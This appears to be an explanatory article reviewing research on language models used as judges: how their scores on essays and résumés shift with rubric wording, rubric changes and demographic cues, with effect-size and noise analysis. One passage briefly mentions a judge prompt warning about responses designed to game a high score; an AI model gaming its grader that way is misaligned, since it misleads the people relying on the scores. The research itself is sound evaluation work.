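# How language models respond to rubric wording and demographic cues when they evaluate people and their work

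## How language models score people and their work

Language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. People use them to evaluate as well as to write. A teacher can ask for a mark on an essay, a recruiter can ask which of two applicants fits a job better, and an AI company can have one model score thousands of another model's answers. A language model used this way is called a judge model. It applies a rubric, which is a written standard with criteria, score levels and sometimes weights.

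A sound evaluator changes its verdict when the standard or the relevant facts change, but not when someone rephrases the standard or when the only new fact is the person's race or gender. Experiments can test how far language models used as judges meet both conditions.

The practice is established in schools and hiring but not universal. In spring 2026, Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found that 62% of 545 US school teachers had used AI for their work. Of those users, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all the teachers surveyed. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports from a Gallup survey that 58% of US public-school teachers get no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. In hiring, SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025, and 27% reported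 AI use in recruiting, more than in any other area of their work. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses in recruiting. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much higher figure of roughly 90% of employers, but qualifies it with "allegedly". Both hiring figures cover AI tools in general, not just language models.

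### From assignment to mark

In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026). The researchers built each prompt from blocks in a fixed order. An opening line cast the model as an experienced examiner at the university, and the next block gave the task: "Mark the submission below on the institution's 0-100 scale." Some prompts then gave a rubric, either the university's full text or a short one with a line for each grade. The short Cambridge rubric described a First, the top class of degree, as "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis". Other optional blocks gave the share of earlier students in each grade, or a method,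 such as settling on a degree class before choosing the exact mark.

The model returned a mark, a statement of its confidence and a probability for every mark the university allows. Each request was separate and included nothing from the others, so one assignment could not affect the mark of the next. Corsi and colleagues also removed anything that could identify the student. Everyday evaluations often lack that precaution, since an essay may have a name at the top and a résumé is entirely about a person.

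*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for judge models: scoring one answer by itself, picking the better of two, or scoring an answer against a reference answer. A model screening résumés may rank applicants or, if the prompt allows it, decline to choose. Many prompts also ask for a written rationale. The one in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) requires feedback based strictly on the rubric, followed by a score from 0 to 4.

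However, a rationale is poor evidence of what produced the score. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports, cites work by Ye and colleagues in which extra cues in the prompt shifted judges' verdicts, usually without any mention of the cues in the judges' replies. Researchers therefore change one part of the input and check whether the score changes.

### Five changes to one essay

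Suppose a sixteen-year-old writes an essay arguing that the town should make its buses free. The claim is clear, the evidence is half convincing and the spelling is terrible. The teacher's rubric allows up to 4 points for the claim, 4 for the evidence and 2 for spelling. A grader who applies the rubric exactly would give 4, 2 and 0, for a total of 6 out of 10.

| Change | In the bus essay | Should the score move? |
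|---|---|---|
| Adding a rubric | The teacher first asks only for a mark out of ten, then asks again with the rubric | Unclear |
| Rewording the rubric | "Gives evidence for the claim" becomes "Provides evidence in support of the claim" | No |
| Changing the rubric's substance | Spelling no longer counts, and its 2 points go to the claim | Yes, from 6 to 8 |
| Adding demographic information | A note appears: "The writer is a Black girl" | Unclear |
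| Swapping one demographic label for another | "A Black girl" becomes "a white girl" | No |

The substantive change to the rubric lets us predict the direction and size of each essay's score change, which differ from essay to essay. A second student's essay, with perfect spelling, a middling claim and the same middling evidence, also scores 6 (2, 2 and 2) under the old rubric but should score 5 under the new one. A judge model that had only become more generous would seem to apply the new rubric correctly to the bus essay but not to this one.

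We can't predict how adding a rubric will change a model's marks, because the model already marks by a standard it acquired in training, and nobody can inspect that standard directly. If it resembles the teacher's, the marks should stay the same, and if not, they should change. Corsi and colleagues found that the full university rubric raised Gemini 3 Flash's average error, measured against human marks, by 1.26 marks, but changed the average error of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by no more than 0.06. The near-zero change fits equally well with a model that ignored the rubric, one that was already marking by a similar standard, or one whose marks moved up and down in ways that cancelled out.

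The added note about the writer is also ambiguous because it both mentions the writer's identity and specifies a particular one. If the mark rises by half a point, the model may favour Black girls, or it may add half a point whenever a prompt contains a personal note. A run with "a white girl" separates the two explanations. The version without a note is not a neutral baseline either, since the writing itself can hint at its author's identity. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which machine scores varied with the gender, race or first language that models could infer from the text.

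Some facts about a writer can properly affect the mark. If a rubric makes allowances for pupils who are still learning English, for example, a note that the writer is one of them should raise the score. Race and gender have no role in an ordinary essay rubric, so tests of bias concentrate on them.

### Demographic cues and the name experiment

A demographic cue is information that states or suggests a person's group membership. The note on the bus essay is an explicit cue because it states the group. A first name is an implicit cue because it only makes it more likely that the person belongs to a group. Castleman and colleagues used both kinds on résumés for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Their implicit cues included names strongly associated with a race and gender, and their explicit cues included an award from a professional association for the group.

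A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are identical except for one deliberately changed feature, such as the bus essay with "a Black girl" and with "a white girl". Castleman and colleagues' résumé pairs fit this definition less strictly, because the researchers also reworded the duplicate while keeping its qualifications the same.

The best-known model for these tests is a field experiment on human employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). British researchers had sent out matched job applications since at least 1970, and American researchers had sent matched pairs of actors to interviews. But actors are expensive, never match perfectly, and know the purpose of the study, so Bertrand and Mullainathan used written applications. They took names from Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979 and kept those that were far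 more common among one race than the other. Then they asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but did not seem so to many people.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent four per advertisement, two of higher quality and two of lower, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight additional years of work experience.

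The names also affected how much a good résumé helped. Higher quality raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones. This difference was smaller when the researchers ranked quality with a statistical model instead of their own judgment. An identity cue can therefore change how strongly an evaluator responds to merit, as well as shift everyone's result by a fixed amount.

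Names are an imperfect stand-in for race, because some employers may not have noticed them and a name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for an effect of class by comparing each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Their study also measured callbacks, which are only the first step towards a job.

The design is easier to carry out with judge models. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the 2004 experiment compared averages over many employers. A model without memory between requests can score both versions.

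Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, connect such pairs to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Under that definition, a decision must stay the same when a person's protected attribute, such as race, is changed and everything the attribute does not influence is held fixed. A name swap is a narrower test because it also holds fixed the schools and jobs on the résumé, which race may well have influenced, so a model can pass it and still reproduce earlier disadvantages.

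### How models acquire their standards

A judge model's reaction to a name or a rubric comes from its training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with any associations between names, groups and occupations in the text. After pretraining, it can continue an essay but does not reliably follow an instruction to grade one.

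Everything after that is post-training. It often begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. This makes the model much more likely to respond to a rubric with a score in the requested form, rather than simply continue the text.

Developers then usually have people or another language model compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. They use many of these preferences to train a reward model, which gives any response a number estimating how highly the people or model that made the comparisons would rate it.

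In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses, a reward model or some other check scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A judge model with a written prompt can also do the scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes such a prompt for tasks with no answer key. The prompt contains an instruction to give a whole-number score from 0 to 9 and a warning to look out for responses designed to get a high score. If a demographic cue affects a scorer's ratings, reinforcement learning could pass that effect on to the model being trained.

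### Effect size and run-to-run variation

Studies mark on different scales, so they often report a standardised effect size, which is a difference divided by a measure of spread. The usual version, Cohen's *d*, is

*d* = (average score in condition A − average score in condition B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

If essays score 0.3 points higher under one label than under another, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

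The size of an effect depends greatly on which standard deviation is used to divide the gap in marks. Human marks for the Cambridge assignments in Corsi and colleagues' main test had a standard deviation of 9.0, and the standard deviation of Gemini 3 Flash's marks was 0.46 times as large. A gap of 2 marks is therefore an effect of 0.22 using the human standard deviation and 0.48 using the model's.

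Paired experiments often use another version, *dz*, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, so a given average change produces a larger *dz* when the individual changes are more consistent. The full rubric's 1.26-mark increase in Gemini's error had a *dz* of 0.33. When Corsi and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.6 against bunching its marks in the middle, its error rose by only 0.21 marks, but *dz* was still 0.30 because the change varied much less between assignments. Judging whether a student would notice the change therefore also requires the raw difference.

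A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Models ordinarily choose each word partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but results from commercial services still vary. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated an identical run. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome switched between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2% of the prompts. The overall score stayed steady because the switches went both ways. Of the 105 switches between the first two runs, 56 favoured one model and 49 the other.

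The effect of a prompt change should therefore be compared with the variation between unchanged repeats. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the original set-up. Unchanged repeats of the two set-ups differed in 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, so the new instructions account for only the 6.7 percentage points above the average of those two rates.

Verdicts also switched more often in close cases. When the original verdict was an exact tie, 43.4% changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when the preference was strong. This matters for tests of bias because two equally qualified applicants are a close case by design. Some reversals after a name swap will therefore be noise, but they indicate bias if they favour one group more often than the other.

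The amount of noise varies with the model and the task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgment across all three runs in 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. Marking was far steadier when Corsi and colleagues rescored 165 assignments five times. The degree class stayed the same for 99.4% of assignments with Gemini 3 Flash, 98.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 86.7% with GPT-5.4.

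Repeated scoring makes a model's score more consistent but does not make it correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen on Portuguese and English essays, with each essay scored at least three times. One or two scorings were enough for a fairly reproducible result, but on the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on the same essays. Such differences in harshness largely cancel out when a researcher compares one model's scores for an essay and an altered version of it, but they remain when raw scores are compared between models.

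## An experiment that varied the rubric and demographic information together

Nobody could say in advance whether two of the changes to the bus essay, adding a rubric and adding a note about the writer, should affect its score. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a study from the March 2026 conference of the Comparative and International Education Society (CIES), measured the effects of both, separately and together. The combination matters because a teacher who pastes a rubric into a chatbot may also mention who the student is, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. The researchers also summarised the work in a poster, *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, for the American Educational Research Association (AERA) conference in April.

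### The texts and the four conditions

The writing came from 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 who took part in Project Personality, a randomised trial of short online mental-health exercises. Each had answered three open-ended prompts about personal growth and social and emotional experiences, and the researchers joined the three answers into one text. In May 2025, they used two models from 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, to score the texts. They chose these models because both were popular and teachers could use them easily without technical training.

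Each model scored the texts in four conditions: with the text alone, with demographic information about the student, with a rubric, and with both. The researchers always asked for a score out of 100 and a justification, and they cleared the chat history between sessions.

The rubric had five criteria, each with four levels. The researchers adapted it from the 6+1 Traits of Writing, a framework for assessing school writing, and from rubrics of the National Council of Teachers of English. Four people used it to score 5% of the responses and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of .87, where 1 is perfect agreement. So people can apply the rubric consistently, but the study did not compare the models' scores with human scores.

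The trial had recorded the students' race, gender identity and sexual orientation, but not their religion or social class, so the researchers simulated those. They based the class categories on access to community resources such as healthcare and specialty shops, and the religious categories on major world traditions and secular groups.

### How the two effects combined

Average scores were fairly high, at roughly 73 to 82. The researchers compared the conditions with a linear mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that accounts for having several scores per student and per judge. Compared with the text alone, demographic information raised scores by 2.22 points and the rubric lowered them by 3.04. With both, scores were 0.50 points higher than with the text alone, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .054).

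If each addition had the same effect with or without the other, the two together should have lowered scores by 0.82 points, since 2.22 − 3.04 = −0.82. They raised them by 0.50 instead. The gap between the prediction and the result is the interaction:

0.50 − (−0.82) = 1.32 points.

The same numbers can be laid out to show the effect of each addition with and without the other.

| Difference from text alone, in points | No rubric | Rubric | Effect of the rubric |
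|---|---|---|---|
| No demographic information | 0 | −3.04 | −3.04 |
| Demographic information | +2.22 | +0.50 | −1.72 |
| Effect of demographic information | +2.22 | +3.54 | |

Telling the models about the student raised scores by an average of 2.22 points without a rubric and 3.54 points with one. The researchers conclude that the effects of the rubric and the demographic information offset each other, and their combined effect was close to zero, but the rubric did not make the models less responsive to demographic information. A teacher who added a rubric to stop a student's identity from affecting the mark would, on average, have made the problem slightly worse. This strengthens the researchers' recommendation to use rubrics without demographic information.

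The summary gives no significance test for the interaction, but its other numbers allow a rough one. A *p*-value of .054 for a difference of 0.50 implies a standard error of about 0.26. If scores were equally noisy in all four conditions, the standard error of the interaction would be √2 times as large, or about 0.37. The interaction of 1.32 would then be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.0. The true interval could be wider if the conditions affected some students' scores much more than others'.

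It is not certain what the 0.50 refers to. Regressions of this kind often report the interaction itself as the last coefficient. If the 0.50 is the interaction, scores with both additions would be 0.32 points below those for the text alone, and demographic information would still have a larger effect with the rubric (2.72 points) than without it (2.22). However, the summary describes the 0.50 as showing no significant difference from the text-only condition, which fits the reading in the table better.

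The experiment does not show why the interaction occurs. One possibility is that models rarely give scores near 100, so a rubric that lowers scores leaves more room for increases. Another is that with a five-criterion rubric, a model can score leniently on each criterion, and the increases add up. Scores for each criterion might help distinguish these explanations, but the summary includes only totals.

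### Lower scores and closer agreement

The researchers interpret the lower scores under the rubric as a sign of "a more precise and structured evaluative approach", but lower scores are not necessarily more precise, and the rubric may have suited these texts badly. Schleider and colleagues (2022) recruited adolescents with elevated symptoms of depression for the original trial. According to Cohen and colleagues (2022) in *Linguistic distancing predicts response to a digital single-session intervention for adolescent depression*, the exercise taught participants that personal traits and symptoms can change. Interventions of this type ask teenagers to advise a hypothetical peer, according to the National Elf Service's *Just one shot at it*. The resulting texts averaged only 109 words. A short, warm reply to a struggling peer can do everything the exercise asked for and still lose points for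 development or organisation under a rubric for school writing.

Rubrics do not always lower scores. *Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring From Rubrics to Calibration* (2026), a study in a journal for high-school researchers, found that a rubric made DeepSeek-R1, a later model from the same company, score essays too generously and reduced its accuracy from 37.6% to 29.8%. This is weaker evidence than a large trial, but it shows that the drop of 3.04 points may be specific to this rubric, these texts and these two models.

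The better argument for the rubric is that it made the models agree more. When they had the rubric but no demographic information, their scores correlated at .76, the highest in any condition. When they had both, the correlation was only .38. The share of the variation in one model's scores that the other's could predict (the square of the correlation) fell from 58% to 14%.

A correlation does not change if one model adds the same number of points to every student's score, so a uniform bonus for students with demographic information can't explain the drop to .38. The two models must have ranked the students in increasingly different orders, which means many individual scores moved by much more or much less than the average. Random variation might account for some of this, but it was also present in the rubric-only condition, so it can explain the drop only if the extra information made the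 models less consistent.

The researchers could have checked this by running each condition twice. They compared each model's scores between conditions and found correlations of .69 to .81 for ChatGPT-4o and .61 to .76 for DeepSeek-V2. But those correlations reflect both the effect of changing the prompt and the variation between runs of the same prompt, which was large in some of the previous section's experiments.

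Closer agreement doesn't show greater accuracy either, because two models can make the same mistake. Checking accuracy requires trusted scores, such as those in the dataset behind The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, where expert raters scored around 24,000 school essays. Without trusted scores, the researchers' claim that demographic information "inflated" the models' scores is hard to defend. If ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 were too harsh when they saw only the text, a rise of 2.22 points would have brought them closer to the right mark, although for a bad reason.

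### Which students' scores rose

The researchers also compared scores with and without demographic information for separate groups, in the conditions without a rubric.

| Group | Average change in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| White | +1.73 | < .001 |
| Hispanic or Latinx | +1.75 | .018 |
| Mixed-race | +2.16 | .005 |
| Transgender and gender-diverse | +2.16 | .003 |
| LGBQ+ | +1.65 | < .001 |

Changes were not significant for Asian students, Black students, students in the "Other" racial category, male students or nonbinary students. With at least ten groups tested, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a *p*-value below .005, and the *p*-value for Hispanic students is clearly above that.

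The researchers suggest overcorrection, in which training against bias makes a model favour the groups that developers wanted to protect. The results by race give this little support, because White students gained almost exactly as much as Hispanic students and Black students had no significant gain. A simpler explanation is that both models scored more generously when a prompt contained personal details of any kind.

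However, the results can't rule out a special advantage for some groups. The summary doesn't include the number of Black students or the size of the change for them, so they may have gained as much as white students in a sample too small to show it. The groups also overlap, since LGBQ+ students made up 79.2% of the sample and presumably included many of the white students. Because the information about each student covered several characteristics, a rise among white students could be a response to their sexual orientation, their simulated religion or the mere presence of a description.

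The overall effect of 2.22 points is also larger than the change for any group in the table. If LGBQ+ students gained 1.65 points and made up 79.2% of the sample, the other students must have gained about 4.4 points to bring the average to 2.22. That would be the opposite of overcorrection in favour of LGBQ+ students. The regression and the group comparisons may have used different sets of scores, or the regression may have adjusted for other factors, but the summary does not explain the difference.

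The simulated characteristics could have provided a cleaner test. A companion study of the same texts, *Feedback or Filtering?*, describes assigning religion and class by stratified randomisation, which spreads the labels evenly across the sample. Labels assigned this way have no systematic connection with the quality of the writing, so a difference in scores between students labelled Christian and students labelled Jewish would indicate bias. The summary reports that scores rose both for students labelled as observing Christmas and Easter and for those labelled as observing Passover and Hanukkah, but it does not compare the two increases. One drawback of random labels is that some will contradict what a student wrote about family or faith.

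The study never swapped one race or gender label for another. The Stanford study in FutureEd's *From the Field* did so on identical essays. *EDUBIAS* (Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy, 2026) compared several kinds of demographic signal with a baseline that had no information about the student.

The text-only condition probably still contained demographic cues. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 argumentative essays and found that it could infer a student's gender and first-language background to some extent. Personal writing about growth and relationships may well reveal more than argumentative essays do. The 2.22-point rise is therefore the effect of stating a student's identity outright, on top of whatever the models had already inferred from the text.

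### The difference between ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2

According to the conference summary, ChatGPT-4o was more sensitive to the rubric and DeepSeek-V2 to demographic cues. The researchers infer that architecture, training data and alignment methods significantly affect how fair a model's scores are. The AERA poster instead calls ChatGPT "more input-sensitive" and DeepSeek "more reactive to demographics", where "input" could mean the rubric alone or the rubric and the demographic information together.

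Neither document has separate coefficients for the two models. The overall rise of 2.22 points could be the average of a 1-point rise for ChatGPT-4o and a 3.44-point rise for DeepSeek-V2, or the two rises could have been nearly equal. The summary reports a significant effect of the model on scores (χ²(1) = 58.05), but a test of that kind ordinarily shows only that one model gives higher scores overall, as ChatGPT-4o did. The researchers would need to test whether the rubric's effect differed between the models.

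If ChatGPT-4o's scores did move further than DeepSeek-V2's when the rubric was added, ChatGPT-4o may have applied the criteria more faithfully. Its usual standard may also have been further from the rubric than DeepSeek-V2's, or any long list of criteria may have made it stricter. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers added a rubric but never reworded it or changed what it rewarded.

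The inference about training is weaker still. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 come from different companies and differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training. Any of these might cause a difference in their scores, as might the instructions or settings of the services through which people use them. Comparing the two models can't show which one was responsible. To isolate the effect of one stage of training, researchers need versions of the same model that differ only in that stage.

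### How the written justifications changed

*Feedback or Filtering?* examined what the models wrote about the students as well as the scores they gave. It added a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview from 2025, to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2. Each model scored the 652 texts with and without demographic information, and this time neither condition included a rubric.

Scores were again higher with demographic information. Gemini had the largest shift, with an effect size of 1.01, which is large by the usual convention, but the summary leaves out which kind of effect size it is. If it is Cohen's *d* and Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the average rise was about 8 points. If it is *dz* and the changes in score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the average rise was only about 2 points. We therefore can't tell from the effect size whether Gemini's scores rose by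 more than the 2.22 points in the four-condition study.

Two people per condition sorted the models' justifications into themes without being told whether the prompts had included demographic information. They agreed well, with kappa values of .84 and .76 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). The models' comments emphasised emotional insight and connection when the prompts had no demographic information, and dealt more with grammar, structure and clarity when it was included. *Beyond the Score*, the AERA abstract of this work, says this change often gave formal structure more weight than emotional depth or cultural expression.

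The researchers think this shift probably contributed to the higher scores, because the students generally wrote competently. That is plausible, but the models may have raised the scores for another reason and then produced comments to match. Asking the models for separate scores for emotional insight and grammar, with and without the demographic information, would be a more direct test.

Students read the comments, so the change in them matters even if it had no effect on the scores. One student in the study, Quinn, was secular, queer and transgender. When the models had this information, Quinn's scores rose and the models praised the informal, peer-like tone as authentic. Mara had a similar gender identity and sexual orientation but was two years younger and labelled Jewish. Her scores did not change, and the models criticised her concise, empathetic writing as underdeveloped. Quinn and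 Mara wrote different texts, so we can't conclude that age or religion made the difference.

Comparing responses to the same text with and without demographic information is more informative. In one case, the models praised a blunt comment for its honesty when the student was anonymous, but treated it as a sign of disengagement when they had the student's details. In another, they treated a reference to fan fiction as playful, but as off-topic once the prompt included the student's race and religion. These examples show that a model can become more generous on average while judging some students' writing more harshly. They don't establish how often such reversals happen, because the researchers picked three of their five cases for their unusual responses.

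## Measuring whether a model responds to the right changes

The four-condition study could show that scores changed, but not whether they should have. Researchers can predict how a judge model should respond when they reword a rubric or change what it rewards, so they can count its right and wrong reactions. Many tests only make changes that should not matter, such as a new order or a longer answer, and give credit when the verdict stays the same.

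Stability of that kind is easy to achieve. A model that passes every essay will never change its verdict because someone reworded the rubric or swapped the student's name. It can also look accurate, because if a teacher passes 90 essays out of 100, a model that passes all 100 agrees with the teacher 90% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers. They criticise exact-match agreement, the usual check, because it doesn't correct for chance and so overstates how well a judge tells good work from bad.

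### Invariance and construct sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set out a test with two halves. They write a judge model as a function,

*J*(*x*, *c*) = *y*,

where *x* is the item, *c* is the criterion and *y* is the verdict. Each item also has a correct verdict, *y*\*(*x*, *c*). An edit *T* turns the item *x* into *Tx*. If the correct verdict stays the same, the edit preserves the construct, meaning the quality that the criterion is about. If the correct verdict is different, the edit changes the construct.

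Whether an edit should change a mark depends on the criterion. Making the bus essay more formal should affect its mark for tone but not its mark for evidence. The size of the edit is not a reliable guide, since replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false, while rewriting a paragraph can leave its claims as true as before.

A judge's profile consists of two probabilities:

*S* = probability that *J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*), for edits that preserve the construct

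*R* = probability that *J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*), for edits that change it

*S* is invariance and *R* is construct sensitivity. A perfect judge scores 1 on both. Castleman and colleagues make a similar distinction in their résumé tests between picking the better-qualified candidate (criterion validity) and declining to choose between equally qualified candidates (discriminant validity).

Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have any combination of *S* and *R*, so neither can be inferred from the other. Their two extreme cases are a judge that never changes its verdict, with a profile of (1, 0), and a hypothetical judge that changes it after every edit, with a profile of (0, 1). Both judges are useless, yet each averages 0.5, as does a judge that tosses a coin for each pass or fail verdict and has a profile of (0.5, 0.5).

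An average above 0.5 is still ambiguous. The (*S*, *R*) profiles (0.95, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.95) both average 0.65, although the first judge misses most of the changes that matter and the second reacts to most of those that don't. Giving invariance more weight makes the problem worse, because a judge that never changes its judgment can then outscore a better one. With a weight of 0.8 on *S* and 0.2 on *R*, that judge scores 0.8, while a judge at (0.85, 0.5) scores 0.78. Chen and colleagues extend the objection to the harmonic mean. It is weaker there, because the harmonic mean gives zero to both the judge that never changes its judgment and the one that always does, but the harmonic mean still can't distinguish the two lopsided profiles.

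Construct sensitivity is hard to interpret without a measure of invariance. A judge that changes 40% of its verdicts after meaningful edits is distinguishing them from trivial edits if it changes only 2% after trivial ones, but not if it changes 40% after those too.

### Comparing judges at matched invariance

A judge's profile also depends on the cut-off between verdicts. If a model gives scores out of ten and the pass mark is zero, every essay passes, so *S* is 1 and *R* is 0. As the pass mark moves towards the middle of the model's scores, more edits, both relevant and irrelevant, change the verdict. Each model therefore has a curve of possible profiles, and its default setting is one point on that curve.

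Comparing *R* at default settings can rank two judges in the wrong order. Suppose one judge changes its verdict after 90% of edits of any kind, so its *S* is 0.1 and its *R* is 0.9. Another has an *S* of 0.95 and an *R* of 0.1. The first has nine times the construct sensitivity, but it reacts just as often to edits that shouldn't matter. If the second would have the higher *S* at every level of *R*, it is the better judge. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every model for a graded score, applied the cut-offs themselves, and compared the models at settings where *S* was at least 0.90.

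Seven mostly small, inexpensive models from 2025 and 2026 were tested on judging whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims widened their scope, for example by extending a finding to a larger population. Others made the claims stronger by deleting a hedge such as "may", dropping a condition or adding a word such as "substantially". The control edits changed only the formatting, the formality or the order of clauses.

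On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits (*S* = 0.945) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim (*R* = 0.319). The last column below shows *R* minus the rate at which verdicts changed after control edits (1 − *S*).

| Judge model | *S* | *R* | *R* − (1 − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
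| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

A test of stability alone would rank Llama 4 Scout joint first, although it missed nine in ten meaningful changes. The models are only loosely matched on *S*, which ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. When the last column adjusts for this, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite moves ahead of Nemotron 3 Nano. All seven models were better at detecting wider scope (0.383 on average) than greater strength (0.262). They were worst at detecting a deleted hedge (0.210).

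These values of *R* may understate what the models detected, because a model can lower its grade slightly without crossing the cut-off. *S* may be too high, because it is based on only three kinds of control edit. Chen and colleagues report using four domains but don't name them or give separate results for each, so the results don't establish that the pattern holds beyond scientific claims.

### Who decides what the correct verdict is

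Measuring construct sensitivity requires knowing which edits should change the verdict. If a language model decides this, the test may only measure whether two models miss the same changes. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used one family of models to write edits and another to check them. An early version of their test kept an edit only if the checking model judged that it widened the claim. That model rejected all 12 verified strength edits it was given, each time acknowledging the change but judging that it didn't matter. Filtering edits this way would have limited the test to changes that models easily recognize.

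The researchers had three people decide instead. For each of the 478 pairs of sentences, each person independently judged which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, without knowing which one had been edited. A type of edit counted only if pairs of annotators agreed at least 75% of the time, a threshold set in advance. Overall agreement was 85.2%. The final test contained the 246 meaningful edits and 96 control edits for which the majority's answer matched the intended one.

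Two kinds of control edit did not meet the standard, and both made sentences longer. Some of the padding added claims, such as "as is well known," that the evidence may not support. Even after the researchers filtered out such phrases, one annotator still treated a more exact description as a change to the claim. People do not always agree on what counts as rewording, so a researcher who assumes that a paraphrase is neutral may blame the model for responding to a real difference in meaning.

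### Changing the rubric while the item stays the same

Chen and colleagues hold the criterion *c* fixed and edit the item *x*, so their test measures whether a model detects changes to a text, not whether it would apply a different rubric. A model that always marks by its own standard could do well on the test if that standard happened to resemble the criterion.

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar instead changes *c* and keeps *x* the same, to measure a property Uyar calls criterion fidelity. Each test has two candidate answers and four versions of the criterion: the original, two paraphrases, and an altered version under which the other candidate should win. A judge passes only if it picks the right winner all four times. This is stricter than *R*, which counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction.

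In the harder of two tasks, the candidates are two short, true biographies of the same person that differ in one fact. In one pair, one biography says the writer Loretta Graziano Breuning works on happiness, and the other says she works on management. The original rubric gives more weight to one of these facts and the altered rubric gives more weight to the other, so only the rubric determines which biography should win. Uyar ran 600 such tests on two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the expected score from random guessing.

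| Result on the biographies | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the original rubric | 78.3% | 72.7% | 50% |
| Right under all four versions | 49.8% | 21.7% | 6% |
| If right at first, also right under both paraphrases | 89.6% | 77.5% | 25% |
| If right at first, also right under the altered rubric | 74.0% | 42.9% | 50% |

Part of the drop from the first row to the second occurs because being right four times is harder than being right once. The bottom row is more informative. It shows that when Llama-3.1-8B had chosen correctly under the original rubric, it chose correctly less than half the time once the rubric favoured the other biography. Both models did much better with paraphrases than with the altered rubric, so their main fault was reacting too little to changes in meaning rather than too much to changes in wording.

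In the easier task, the models received an answer key and chose which of two answers matched it. Both were right every time under the original key, and right under all four versions in 98.3% (Qwen) and 97.2% (Llama) of tests. In one of the few failures, Qwen clearly followed its own knowledge instead of the key. Asked about the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, it chose the dobra, the real currency, even when the key gave the Eastern Caribbean dollar.

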